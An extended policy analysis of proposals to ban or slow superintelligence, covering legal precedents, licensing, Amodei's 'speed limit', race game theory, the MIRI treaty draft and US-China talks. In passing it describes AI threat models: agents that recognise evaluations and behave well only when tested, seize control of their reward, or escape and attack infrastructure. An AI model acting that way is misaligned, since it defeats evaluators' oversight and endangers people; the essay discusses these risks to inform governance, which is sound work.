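| Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975 | Developing, making or keeping germs or toxins without a peaceful justification | Each country sets its own; life in prison in the United States | The Soviet Union broke it on a large scale |
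| US Atomic Energy Act, as Congress amended it in 2004 | Private development or possession of an atomic weapon | Life in prison, with a minimum of 25 years | No private group has built one, as far as anyone knows |
| Scientists' call on mirror bacteria, 2024 | Creating them, unless compelling evidence shows they would be safe | None, since it is not a law | Nobody has announced creating any |

The ban on cloning children is a useful precedent because legislators passed it before anyone had cloned a child, and it didn't stop related science. British researchers could still get a licence to clone embryos for study. But the forbidden act was a single physical step that any doctor would recognise, and few people wanted cloned children. Building superintelligence involves no such step, and some of the world's richest companies want to do it.

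The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors. After joining it, the Soviet Union secretly employed tens of thousands of people on biological weapons, and in 1979 anthrax from a military plant in Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. Talks on adding inspections collapsed in 2001 when the United States rejected the draft. The Convention also permits or forbids work according to its purpose, so scientists may keep anthrax to develop a vaccine but not to make a weapon. That test would not work for superintelligence, because every developer claims a peaceful purpose, and a developer with a peaceful purpose could still lose control of the system.

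The sponsors of the Sanders and Casar bill compare it to the nuclear law, but that law's minimum sentence is longer than the bill's 20-year maximum. It is much easier to enforce, because a bomb needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make, whereas companies already own large numbers of advanced chips for ordinary purposes. The nuclear law also lets the government keep building bombs. A similar exemption would defeat the purpose of a ban on superintelligence, since an uncontrollable system would be just as dangerous in a military laboratory.

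The argument against creating mirror bacteria is the closest parallel to the argument for banning superintelligence. The molecules of living things have a handedness, like gloves, and a mirror bacterium's molecules would have the opposite handedness. In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (2024), Kate Adamala and 37 other scientists warned that such a bacterium could evade immune systems and natural predators, which recognise molecules partly by their shape, and might spread through people, animals and crops. Some of the scientists had previously hoped to create mirror cells. The group put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to create mirror bacteria, but supported research on individual mirror molecules that might make good drugs.

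Supporters of a ban on superintelligence make the same argument about an irreversible danger, and would similarly allow narrow AI. But agreement was easier on mirror bacteria because hardly anyone stood to lose money. The scientists also thought that creating them was at least a decade away, so the fact that nobody has done it yet is weak evidence that their call worked.

### Code as speech, and freedom of research

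American developers could argue that the First Amendment protects their work because computer code is speech. The best-known precedent involves Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student who wanted to publish an encryption program in the 1990s. Federal export rules treated the program as a weapon and required him to get a licence first. A district court held in 1996 that source code is speech, and in 1999 an appeals panel agreed that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The case is a weaker precedent than its fame suggests because the appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion to rehear the case. The government relaxed the rules, and the rehearing never took place.

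Two years later, in *Universal City Studios v. Corley*, another appeals court accepted that a program for unlocking DVDs was speech but upheld an order against posting it online, because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed. By this reasoning, Congress could probably ban training a superintelligence, since running a data centre for months is more like operating a factory than publishing an essay, and the ban would aim to prevent extinction rather than suppress an opinion.

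A ban on publishing a model's weights would be harder to defend, and a ban on scientific papers about training methods would be hardest of all. In 1979 the US government persuaded a judge to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article about how hydrogen bombs work, but it dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. Legislators would do better to forbid the training itself than papers about it.

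Freedom of research also matters apart from its legal protection, because scientists often can't tell in advance what their work will be good for. But they already need permission to experiment on people, because someone other than the scientist bears the risk. Building a superintelligence that might escape control would be an experiment of this kind, with everyone bearing the risk.

Owners of forbidden models might demand compensation. When Kansas banned alcohol, the Supreme Court held in *Mugler v. Kansas* (1887) that the state owed a brewer nothing, even though the ban had made his brewery nearly worthless. The state was preventing harm, not taking the brewery for its own use. AI companies would probably lose for the same reason, though they would have a better claim if the government took their models and used them.

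### Vagueness in criminal law

American courts refuse to enforce a criminal law if ordinary people cannot tell what it forbids, or if it leaves officials free to enforce it as they like. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down the part of a sentencing law that covered crimes presenting "a serious potential risk of physical injury", because judges had to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how dangerous it was.

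The American bill's ban on traits that "could lead to" superintelligence is open to the same complaint, because a court would have to imagine what a model's successors might do. Chesterman makes the related point that it is hard for a law to define, in computational terms, when a machine is too much like a human mind.

But the Court also said in *Johnson* that it generally saw no problem with laws that depend on how risky a person's actual conduct was. A ban would be safer in court if it set exact, testable limits or forbade a particular training method. Congress could also let developers ask the new department for a ruling before they start.

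### Who controls the regulator

Brivael Le Pogam, a co-founder of an AI video company, called Amodei's plan for regulation a very dangerous idea. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he thinks the regulator would be the plan's single point of failure. He complains that Amodei wants to align AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. He also expects the leading companies, which can afford many lawyers, to write the rules and shut out everyone else.

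American politicians already pressure technology companies without having any power to license them. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that in November President Trump and Vice President Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate Jensen Huang as chief executive, and that the board did so. An official who could refuse permission to train a model would have much more leverage.

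Amodei had addressed this in a June essay, which The Context's *Dario Rewrites the AI Policy Debate Around 'the Exponential'* (2026) describes. He wanted to limit the government's power to specific risks and protect companies from political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. It is unclear whether such protections would hold against a determined president.

A flat ban gives officials less discretion than licensing does, because they cannot approve any project, so nobody can buy their approval. The inspectors who enforce the ban would still learn companies' secrets, and some might misuse them. But leaving companies unregulated could also concentrate power, because voters could not remove the executives of a company that had an obedient superintelligence.

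### The case for continuing

Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he thinks the benefits are too great to give up, and he believes companies can build AI safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

Amodei has personal reasons to care about AI's benefits. In his September 2026 essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. This is a strong argument against stopping all AI, but a weaker one against banning only superintelligence, since less general systems might find many of the same cures.

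Most of his argument depends on his belief that companies can build AI safely, since a system that escaped control would deliver neither the cures nor a victory over authoritarian states. AISI's letter suggests that nobody can yet show he is right. And if Anthropic alone decides when to stop, it will have a conflict of interest, because it stands to earn a great deal by continuing.

### Permanent and conditional bans

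Sanders and Casar want a permanent ban, whereas the Statement on Superintelligence calls for one that could be lifted once certain conditions are met. Any later Congress could repeal a permanent ban, so the main difference is who must act to end it. People who want to build the banned systems would have to win a vote to end a permanent ban, while a conditional ban could lapse once officials or scientists certified that its conditions had been met, even if they were mistaken or under pressure.

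A legislature could require both the certificate and a new vote. It could also start with a temporary ban and decide later whether to keep it. California did this with human cloning, which it banned for five years in 1997 and permanently in 2002.

A conditional ban fits the argument from precaution better, since the uncertainty may end. A permanent ban suits people who think humans should never create anything so far above themselves, however safe it is. Some supporters of the Sanders and Casar bill do not call for a permanent ban. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, told the Associated Press that a ban would be good "for the foreseeable future", according to the Los Angeles Times.

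### Licensing and agents nobody can test

Under a licensing system, developers could build powerful AI once a regulator had approved it. The Context compares Amodei's June proposal to how the American government certifies aircraft. Outside testers would check models trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four risks: hacking, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block any model that failed.

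Certification works for aircraft because engineers know a great deal about why planes crash and can test for the causes. To license a superintelligence, a regulator would need a test that could distinguish a safe system from one pretending to be safe. Michael Cohen, Noam Kolt and colleagues, including Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue in *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (2024) that such a test is unlikely to work for one kind of system.

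Developers train long-term planning agents to choose actions that bring the most reward over a long period. A sufficiently capable agent might work out that the surest way to keep getting reward is to seize control of whatever provides it and stop people from interfering. Evaluators would learn little from a test that gave the agent no real opportunity to do this, since it could recognise the test and behave well, but giving it a real opportunity might cause the disaster.

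Cohen and colleagues conclude that regulators should refuse to approve such agents once they are capable enough to be dangerous, and control the resources needed to build them. This rule is narrower than a ban on superintelligence and would leave Bengio's Scientist AI legal. It is also easier to justify than the American bill's list of traits, because Cohen and colleagues explain why the forbidden systems are dangerous and why testing would not help.

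The rule's weakness is that regulators would still have to decide where to set the limit on capability. They could not safely test an agent for the danger, so they would have to infer it from the training method and the amount of computation used. The rule could also come to cover far more than an unusual design, because developers increasingly use rewards to train language models on long tasks.

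Chesterman points out that licensing and liability both work only if the state can enforce its decisions, which it might not be able to do against a superintelligence.

### A legal speed limit

Amodei wants the law to slow developers down without stopping them. In September he wrote that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when testing models for alignment was like experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. Current models can deceive people and act on their own, so he thinks researchers could use "an extra year or two" to greatly reduce the danger.

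Infobae noted that the September essay committed Anthropic only to letting outsiders watch the company. Slowing down depended on action by others, including a government waiver of antitrust law so that competitors could agree on a pace. Amodei also suggested an international limit on the speed of recursive self-improvement, which he compared to the treaties that limited American and Soviet missiles.

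In his essay of 30 November, he asks Congress to act. According to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), companies would have to assess the risks before each training run, before using a model internally, and before releasing it. The internal-use requirement would cover a research agent that a company never sells.

The speed limit would require a company to wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it to improve the abilities of future ones. Freedom Bunker reports that an agency could extend the wait. Amodei compares the limit to a control rod, which slows the chain reaction in a nuclear reactor. Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait of 14 days, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

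Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, tested the idea in a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. A 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers keep working with the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Suppose that the previous model makes research a fraction *k* as fast as the new one would. Over *n* generations of models, a wait of *w* days then costs roughly

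*n* · *w* · (1 − *k*).

With seven generations and *k* at 0.7, a 60-day wait causes a delay of 7 × 60 × 0.3, or 126 days. These inputs are illustrative, and the AI Futures model is more complicated. If the delay grew in proportion to the wait, Congress would need to require a wait of about 174 days per model for a one-year delay. The wait would probably have to be longer, since the 60-day wait produced less delay per day of waiting than the 14-day one.

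The forecast comes from one model of something nobody has seen happen, so the exact figures deserve little trust. But its explanation is convincing, and it suggests that the waiting period alone would not provide the time Amodei wants. His other proposals might add some, because assessing risks before each training run also takes time.

Inspectors could easily check when a company finished training a model, but checking what the company did with it next would be harder. Anthropic exempts safety work from its own waiting period, but the same experiment can show both why a model misbehaves and how to make it more capable. A law with this exemption would need evaluators embedded in companies to decide what counts as safety work.

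A speed limit still has political advantages over a ban. It needs no definition of superintelligence, and Congress could lengthen the wait as models improved. It also suits people who think safety research will succeed given enough time, though those who expect it to fail would see a few extra months as only postponing the same disaster.

### Who supports a ban and who opposes it

Sanders told reporters that developers racing towards a cliff should "hit the brakes" rather than ease off the accelerator, according to Common Dreams. Axios calls him the first prominent American politician to propose an outright ban on superintelligence. Casar, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, wants Democrats to make the ban a priority. Wu (2026) reports in *Progressive Democrats push superintelligence ban* that progressives also want possible presidential candidates to take it up.

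Several employees of AI companies back the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, told the Associated Press that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games". Scholz, speaking for himself and not for Google DeepMind, thinks the most likely result of the current path is an existential catastrophe. Their support shows that people close to the work can favour a ban, but a few signatures are weak evidence of what most of their colleagues think.

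Trump opposes restrictions. "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in," he told the UN General Assembly in September. He uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, so it is unclear whether he has considered the narrower ban. His administration also spends little on checking the technology. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of the American counterpart to Britain's AISI at about $10 million a year, an eighth of AISI's.

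The British government rejects Sobel's bill but has moved towards part of what the bill's supporters want. In a September letter, supporters including 15 former ministers also asked Burnham to use the UK's G20 presidency to seek an international agreement, according to Stan. On 30 November Burnham promised to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI at the G20 in 2027. Breese (2026) had reported in October, in *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety*, that the government was struggling to agree how far its own rules should go.

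10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four guardrails for the compact: people must be able to control AI, developers must be open about the risks, independent experts must be able to check their work, and AI must benefit the public. None of these is a ban. But Burnham also says "humans must always retain control over AI systems", and a government that took this literally would have to forbid any superintelligence that people could not control.

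The Congress that Americans elected in November takes office on 3 January 2027. Lau and colleagues give the Democrats at least 259 seats to 173 in the House of Representatives and 56 to 44 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate. They weren't necessarily voting for a ban, since someone worried about noise from a local data centre could have given the same answer.

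Even if every Democrat supported a ban, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require under current Senate rules. If Trump vetoed it, an override would require two-thirds of both chambers, or 290 representatives and 67 senators, so Democrats would need about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

The new Congress may agree more easily on audits than on a ban. More than two dozen representatives from both parties have formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which plans to write legislation. Lau and colleagues also relay a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, is rewriting the FRONTIER Act to require disclosure and audits of recursive self-improvement and to override only weaker state laws. Her Republican co-author, Jay Obernolte, has not yet accepted the changes.

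## Whether a ban could hold across borders

If one country bans superintelligence, developers elsewhere can carry on, and researchers who want to build it can move. The ban might then do little except give the lead to less careful developers. Scher and colleagues, who drafted a treaty for a worldwide ban, accept much of this objection. They estimate that if only the United States stopped, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If only the United States and China stopped, another developer would probably catch up in a couple of years.

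These estimates date from 2025 and cover only how long followers would need to match the leaders, who may themselves be far from superintelligence. Followers might also slow down without new American models to study. A national ban would therefore delay superintelligence for some time, but it could not prevent it permanently unless other countries joined.

Miotti wants any American ban to come with agreements between allies, a credible threat against anyone who breaks them, and use of the West's control over advanced chips. He says this needs a coalition of strong countries, not a global regulator. The British bill his group drafted would also require the UK to campaign for an international ban.

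### How beliefs about the danger change the race

Suppose two countries, A and B, each decide whether to build superintelligence or hold back. The numbers below are invented. Higher is better, and A's result comes first in each pair. In the first table, both governments think winning the race is safe.

| Winning is safe | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

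A does better by building, whether or not B builds. A gets 4 instead of 3 if B holds back, and 2 instead of 1 if B builds. B reasons the same way, so both build and get 2, although each would have got 3 if both had held back. This is the prisoner's dilemma, in which a promise to hold back gives little assurance unless someone can punish cheating.

In the second table, both governments think that any superintelligence would ruin everyone, whoever built it.

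| Any superintelligence is ruinous | B holds back | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 0 |
| **A builds** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Now neither country can gain by building, and each loses everything if it builds while the other holds back. A treaty would mostly have to deal with accidents and third parties.

Real governments are probably somewhere in between. Let *p* be the chance that superintelligence ruins everyone and *R* the value of ruin. If B holds back, A does better by building only if

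4(1 − *p*) + *pR* > 3.

With *R* at 0, as in the table, A should build if *p* is below 25%. But extinction is surely much worse than losing a race. If *R* is −20, A should build only if *p* is below about 4%. A government that accepted the 10% median from the AI Impacts survey would then hold back as long as its rival did.

If B builds anyway, A still does better by joining in, because it faces the same danger either way and might win. Above the threshold, each country therefore wants to do whatever the other does. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and its outcome depends on whether each country trusts the other to hold back. With *R* at 0 and a 50% chance of ruin, A should hold back if it thinks the chance that B will too is more than one in three. If the chance of ruin is 30%, A needs to be about 78% sure that B will hold back. Inspections could provide that confidence, so they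 are most useful to governments that are worried but not certain of disaster.

The governments may also disagree about whether winning is safe. If B thinks it is, B will build regardless of what A believes, and A's restraint will not protect anyone. A treaty would then need penalties large enough to deter B from building.

### More rivals, less caution

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, work out how much safety competitors would give up in such a race. Each of *n* teams has a capability drawn at random between 0 and *μ* and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the first AI. Its project succeeds with probability *s* and otherwise ends in disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures enmity. If *e* is 1, a rival's success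 is as bad for a team as a disaster.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. Cutting safety by a tiny amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning is worth *se* more than losing. But the cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/*n* of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance when

*s* = *μ* / (*en*),

or teams choose full safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both reduce safety. A larger *μ* increases it, because skill then matters more than cutting corners.

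The table applies their formulas with *μ* set to 1.

| Teams | Enmity | Risk if nobody knows any team's capability | Risk if each team knows only its own | Risk if everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In the model, knowledge of rivals' progress makes the race more dangerous, because a team that knows a rival is close behind has a reason to take fewer precautions. This does not necessarily count against a treaty that depends on inspection, since the model assumes that somebody always builds the AI and that teams can choose only how carefully to do it. Under a ban, inspectors would mainly need to show that nobody was racing, which should reassure rivals. Inspections that also revealed how close each country was to superintelligence could do harm if the treaty later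 collapsed.

### The agreement that MIRI's researchers drafted

A draft that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025 would create a coalition under an Executive Council, at first consisting of only the United States and China, and a technical body to run inspections. Its main limits are much stricter than those in the American bill.

| Activity | Proposed limit |
|---|---|
| Training a new model | Banned above 10^24 operations |
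| Further training of a model that already exists | Banned above 10^23 operations |
| Training without approval and monitoring | Allowed only up to 10^22 operations |
| Keeping AI chips outside monitored sites | At most the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s in one cluster |
| Registering larger clusters and moving them to monitored sites | Within 120 days |
| Inspections of suspected sites | Access within 24 hours, up to 20 times a year in each country |

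DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from 2024, took about 3 × 10^24 operations, so its developers could not have trained it under these rules. Scher and colleagues chose a low limit because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and they chose the chip limit to match. Few hobbyists own sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Those chips would need roughly a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24.

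Owners of large data centres could keep them and continue running existing models. Inspectors would watch the chips with cameras, measure power use and rerun some of the work the owners declared to see whether the results matched. They could also require slow cables between chips, since training a model needs chips to exchange far more data than running a finished one does. If inspectors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

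New chips would be fairly easy to track. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print their finest features. China is developing its own supply chain, which could make tracking harder.

Members would also have to ban the design of better AI chips and research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, could continue. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers and place auditors in some organisations, and members would offer asylum to whistleblowers. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough to keep track of. But a handful of people with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI without anyone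 noticing.

The inspection rules have a serious gap because they are weakest against the two countries most able to build superintelligence. The Executive Council must agree unanimously before anyone inspects a suspected site, so the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. Each would still have its spies and satellites, and its inspectors would be present at every monitored training run. A veto would also look suspicious.

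A country that withdrew would lose access to other members' chips. The draft also tries to make withdrawal less useful. The council could cap chip production to prevent stockpiling, and both powers would have to approve any transfer of chip-making machines, partly in case a country joined, built a chip industry and then left. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which lets members leave with three months' notice, illustrates the danger. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

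Scher and colleagues admit that their agreement would give up useful AI, end the American lead, impose costs on industry and financial markets, and risk exposing secrets to inspectors. They also concede that governments could abuse their power to monitor chips and researchers, though they think an unregulated race carries a greater risk of tyranny. They say restricting research is normally a bad idea. The halt might last decades, and they acknowledge that governments don't yet have the will to begin it.

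### Deterrence without a treaty

If sanctions failed, Scher and colleagues would allow members to disrupt a superintelligence project in self-defence before it succeeded. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) centres its plan on the threat of such disruption. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote it with Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI.

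*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that no great power would let a rival build an AI that could dominate it. A threatened state would sabotage the project, first with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if those failed, perhaps by bombing data centres. Since every state knows this, none should try for a monopoly. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. It also proposes keeping chips and model weights away from terrorists, and investing in each country's own chip-making and defences.

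A major advantage of the plan is that states need little trust in each other. A state only has to know that its rival can damage its data centres, which are large, hot and full of delicate equipment. The plan also works if the rival does not care about extinction and fears only American or Chinese dominance.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney objected in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that a state may not be able to tell how far its rival has progressed, and that nobody knows which step should trigger an attack. An algorithm that makes AI research much faster could look like any other file on a company's computers, whereas a missile launch is obvious. An attack might also only delay the project, since the rival could keep copies of its models and rebuild somewhere better hidden.

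Deterrence could also cause the war it is meant to prevent. A country that expected to fall behind would have a reason to attack early, and bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state would be extremely dangerous. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that states build data centres away from cities and explain in advance how they would escalate. These measures would help, but they don't specify which step is forbidden. A treaty would, so deterrence works better with a treaty than alone. A threat to respond to any training run above 10^24 operations would be much more credible than a threat to respond to a rival's progress in general.

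Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, wrote in an essay published on 22 November 2026 that he found it hard to imagine people keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than they are (reported in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*). If people can't keep control, deterring a monopoly is not enough, because a superintelligence would be dangerous even if several countries had one.

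### Cheaper training and falling limits

Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. If it falls by a factor of *g*, an ability that now takes 10^24 operations will take only 10^22, and so need no approval, after

*t* = ln 100 / ln *g* years.

At a factor of three, that is 4.2 years. The largest unmonitored cluster would have to shrink from 16 chips to about five after one year, and to less than one after three. Governments would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues think would be wrong and doubt is possible. This is their main reason for wanting to restrict research. A single invention can also use up much of the margin. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, produced roughly two years' worth of progress at once.

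More recent estimates differ. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) found somewhat faster progress than earlier work had. METR estimates that Anthropic's overall progress has doubled in pace. If the company's efficiency gains have also doubled in pace, efficiency improves by a factor of nine a year instead of three, and the margin lasts only 2.1 years. That assumption is a guess, because efficiency is only one part of overall progress.

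However, Gundlach and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), found that much of the measured gain appears only when developers train very large models. They concluded that progress for small models has been far slower than people assumed. This would make a ban easier to maintain, since a violator with a few hidden chips would be training small models. If the factor at that scale were 1.5, the margin would last more than 11 years. Research restrictions could slow progress further, but even a well-designed treaty would need someone with the authority to lower its limits quickly. In the draft, the head of the technical body could lower them for 30 days before the council had to agree.

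### Models that already exist

By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the 10^24 FLOP limit. Many of these have open weights, so no treaty can recall them. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using these models and ban only large amounts of further training.

That compromise depended on what models could do at the time. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing AI did not obviously seem able to bring superintelligence much closer just by running. They warned that once a model could automate much of AI research, governments would have to control its use as well as the training of new models, which would take far more intrusive monitoring. Governments may already need some of those controls, given how much of Anthropic's research Claude now leads. Anyone who stole a model capable of automating research could also use it to look for cheaper training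 methods. Each year of delay therefore makes a ban harder to enforce.

### Secret projects and the end of a ban

A government could sign the treaty and cheat, as the Soviet Union did with biological weapons. The table shows whether intelligence services could find each cluster, according to the draft. The training times, added here, assume that each cluster runs as efficiently as the draft's example of 16 chips. The last column is based on the size of Llama 3.1, Meta's 2024 model.

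| Hidden H100s | Chance of discovery | Time to reach 10^24 operations | Time to match Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | High | 3 hours | 4 days |
| 10,000 | Fairly high | 28 hours | 6 weeks |
| 1,000 | Unclear | 12 days | 15 months |
| 100 | Low | 4 months | 12 years |

A secret project could therefore break the limit quite easily with 1,000 chips, but it would need over a year to match a model from 2024. Large projects also employ many people who might report them. So a ban is better at stopping developers from scaling up today's methods than at stopping a new method that needs few chips. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that if leaders suspected a rival had found such a method, they might abandon the treaty and build superintelligence first.

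Lifting the ban could be dangerous too. Suppose the world's stock of chips grew by 20% a year during the ban, and leaks and permitted research made training 1.5 times as efficient each year. After ten years, developers could train models with (1.2 × 1.5)^10, or about 357, times as much effective computation as when the ban began. If all limits ended on one day, developers might cover years of progress in a few months, with little time to test the new models.

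Governments could reduce this danger by raising the limits in steps and testing models at each step. Scher and colleagues would lift restrictions only after alignment researchers had years of success, and they suggest that a single, globally monitored project might then continue the work. Destroying the chips and the factories that make them would prevent a sudden rush more reliably, since rebuilding might take a decade or more. But it would end most of the useful AI that the draft is meant to preserve.

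### What the United States and China have agreed

The first official talks on AI between the United States and China, held in Switzerland in 2024, went badly. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), the Chinese delegation dismissed runaway AI as an almost theoretical worry and turned to American export controls. Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". In terms of the tables above, the two governments were playing different games. They still agreed that November to keep AI out of the command and control of nuclear weapons.

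Interest revived in 2026, after the hacking ability of Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments. TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance* reports that Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May to start a dialogue on AI. In Washington in September, they agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold further talks by November. The American name for these talks is the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, so the name doesn't mean the two governments are negotiating a ban.

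Much about the incident channel remains undecided. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents, and then the two would have to agree on which ones to share. A hotline would not limit what either country builds, but it would be useful if, say, an escaped American agent broke into a Chinese power company and Beijing had to decide whether it was under attack.

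Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, but VOA notes that no written statement included this. The Chinese account, described in The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*, included a promise of greater cooperation on AI. Neither side announced a breakthrough. It is unclear whether officials held the separate talks planned for that month. The presidents may meet next at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

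China says it wants the United Nations to have a central role in governing AI. A foreign ministry spokesman, quoted in Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, described the talks with Washington as one way to work towards that. Trump told the Shenzhen summit that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation", so a UN body looks unlikely while he is president. The two-member council in the MIRI draft, where each member has a veto, might suit him better, but it would give China an equal say over American companies.

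Xi told Trump that they should ensure "AI remains under human control", according to a Chinese state news agency report quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). This is close to the first guardrail of the Manchester Compact, which Burnham hopes to agree at the G20 in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so the British plan gives them another place to negotiate. Agreeing that AI should remain under human control would be much easier than agreeing on which systems that principle forbids.

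In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says an arms control treaty for AI is "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". New American restrictions on chip sales make agreement even harder, since they confirm the suspicion that Sullivan described. But the United States could offer to sell those chips in return for inspections.

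### Whether "others will do it anyway" is an excuse

Elon Musk has indicated that he joined the race because it would happen without him, according to Scher and colleagues. Governments can make the same argument about rival countries. If the argument is correct, a developer that refuses to build superintelligence gives up the benefits without making anyone safer.

Bernard Williams discussed a similar case in 1973. George, a chemist who needs work, is offered a job developing chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone who would pursue the research more eagerly. If only results matter, George should take the job. Williams thought it also mattered that George himself would be doing what he believes is wrong.

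Even judged by results, the excuse is weaker for AI companies. George would replace a keener chemist, whereas a new AI company usually adds a competitor. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, with the same settings as before (maximum enmity and no knowledge of capabilities), a third team raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 67%. A newcomer could still lower the risk if it were unusually careful and found safer methods that its rivals copied. But most developers think they are more careful than their rivals, so a newcomer would have to show that its benefits outweighed the added competitive pressure.

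The excuse also becomes circular when everyone uses it. If five companies each continue only because the other four will, each may be right about the others, but all five could still stop together. Derek Parfit argued in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if the act alone makes no difference. For example, if ten people shoot a prisoner at the same moment, they are not all innocent merely because any nine of the shots would have killed him.

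Defenders of the British slave trade argued that France would take it over if Britain stopped. Parliament banned the trade in 1807 anyway, and Britain then used treaties and its navy against other countries' slave ships. The case for acting alone was stronger then than it is for superintelligence, because every voyage prevented spared people, while one superintelligence built anywhere might be enough for a disaster. A country that stops alone may therefore achieve little, which is a reason to seek an international agreement. Anyone who sincerely says they are building superintelligence only because others will should want such an agreement, since it would remove their reason to build.

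A government has a better excuse for building superintelligence if its rival really would build it and use it for conquest. The threat could justify spying on the rival, strengthening defences and even sabotage. The threat justifies building superintelligence only if the government has good grounds to think it can control the result, because losing control of its own superintelligence would be no better than losing control to its rival's.

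Anyone who builds a technology because a rival might build it first also has to drop that excuse when the facts change. The physicist Joseph Rotblat joined the Manhattan Project because he feared that Germany would build an atomic bomb first. When he learned in late 1944 that the Germans had given up, he left, but nearly all his colleagues stayed.
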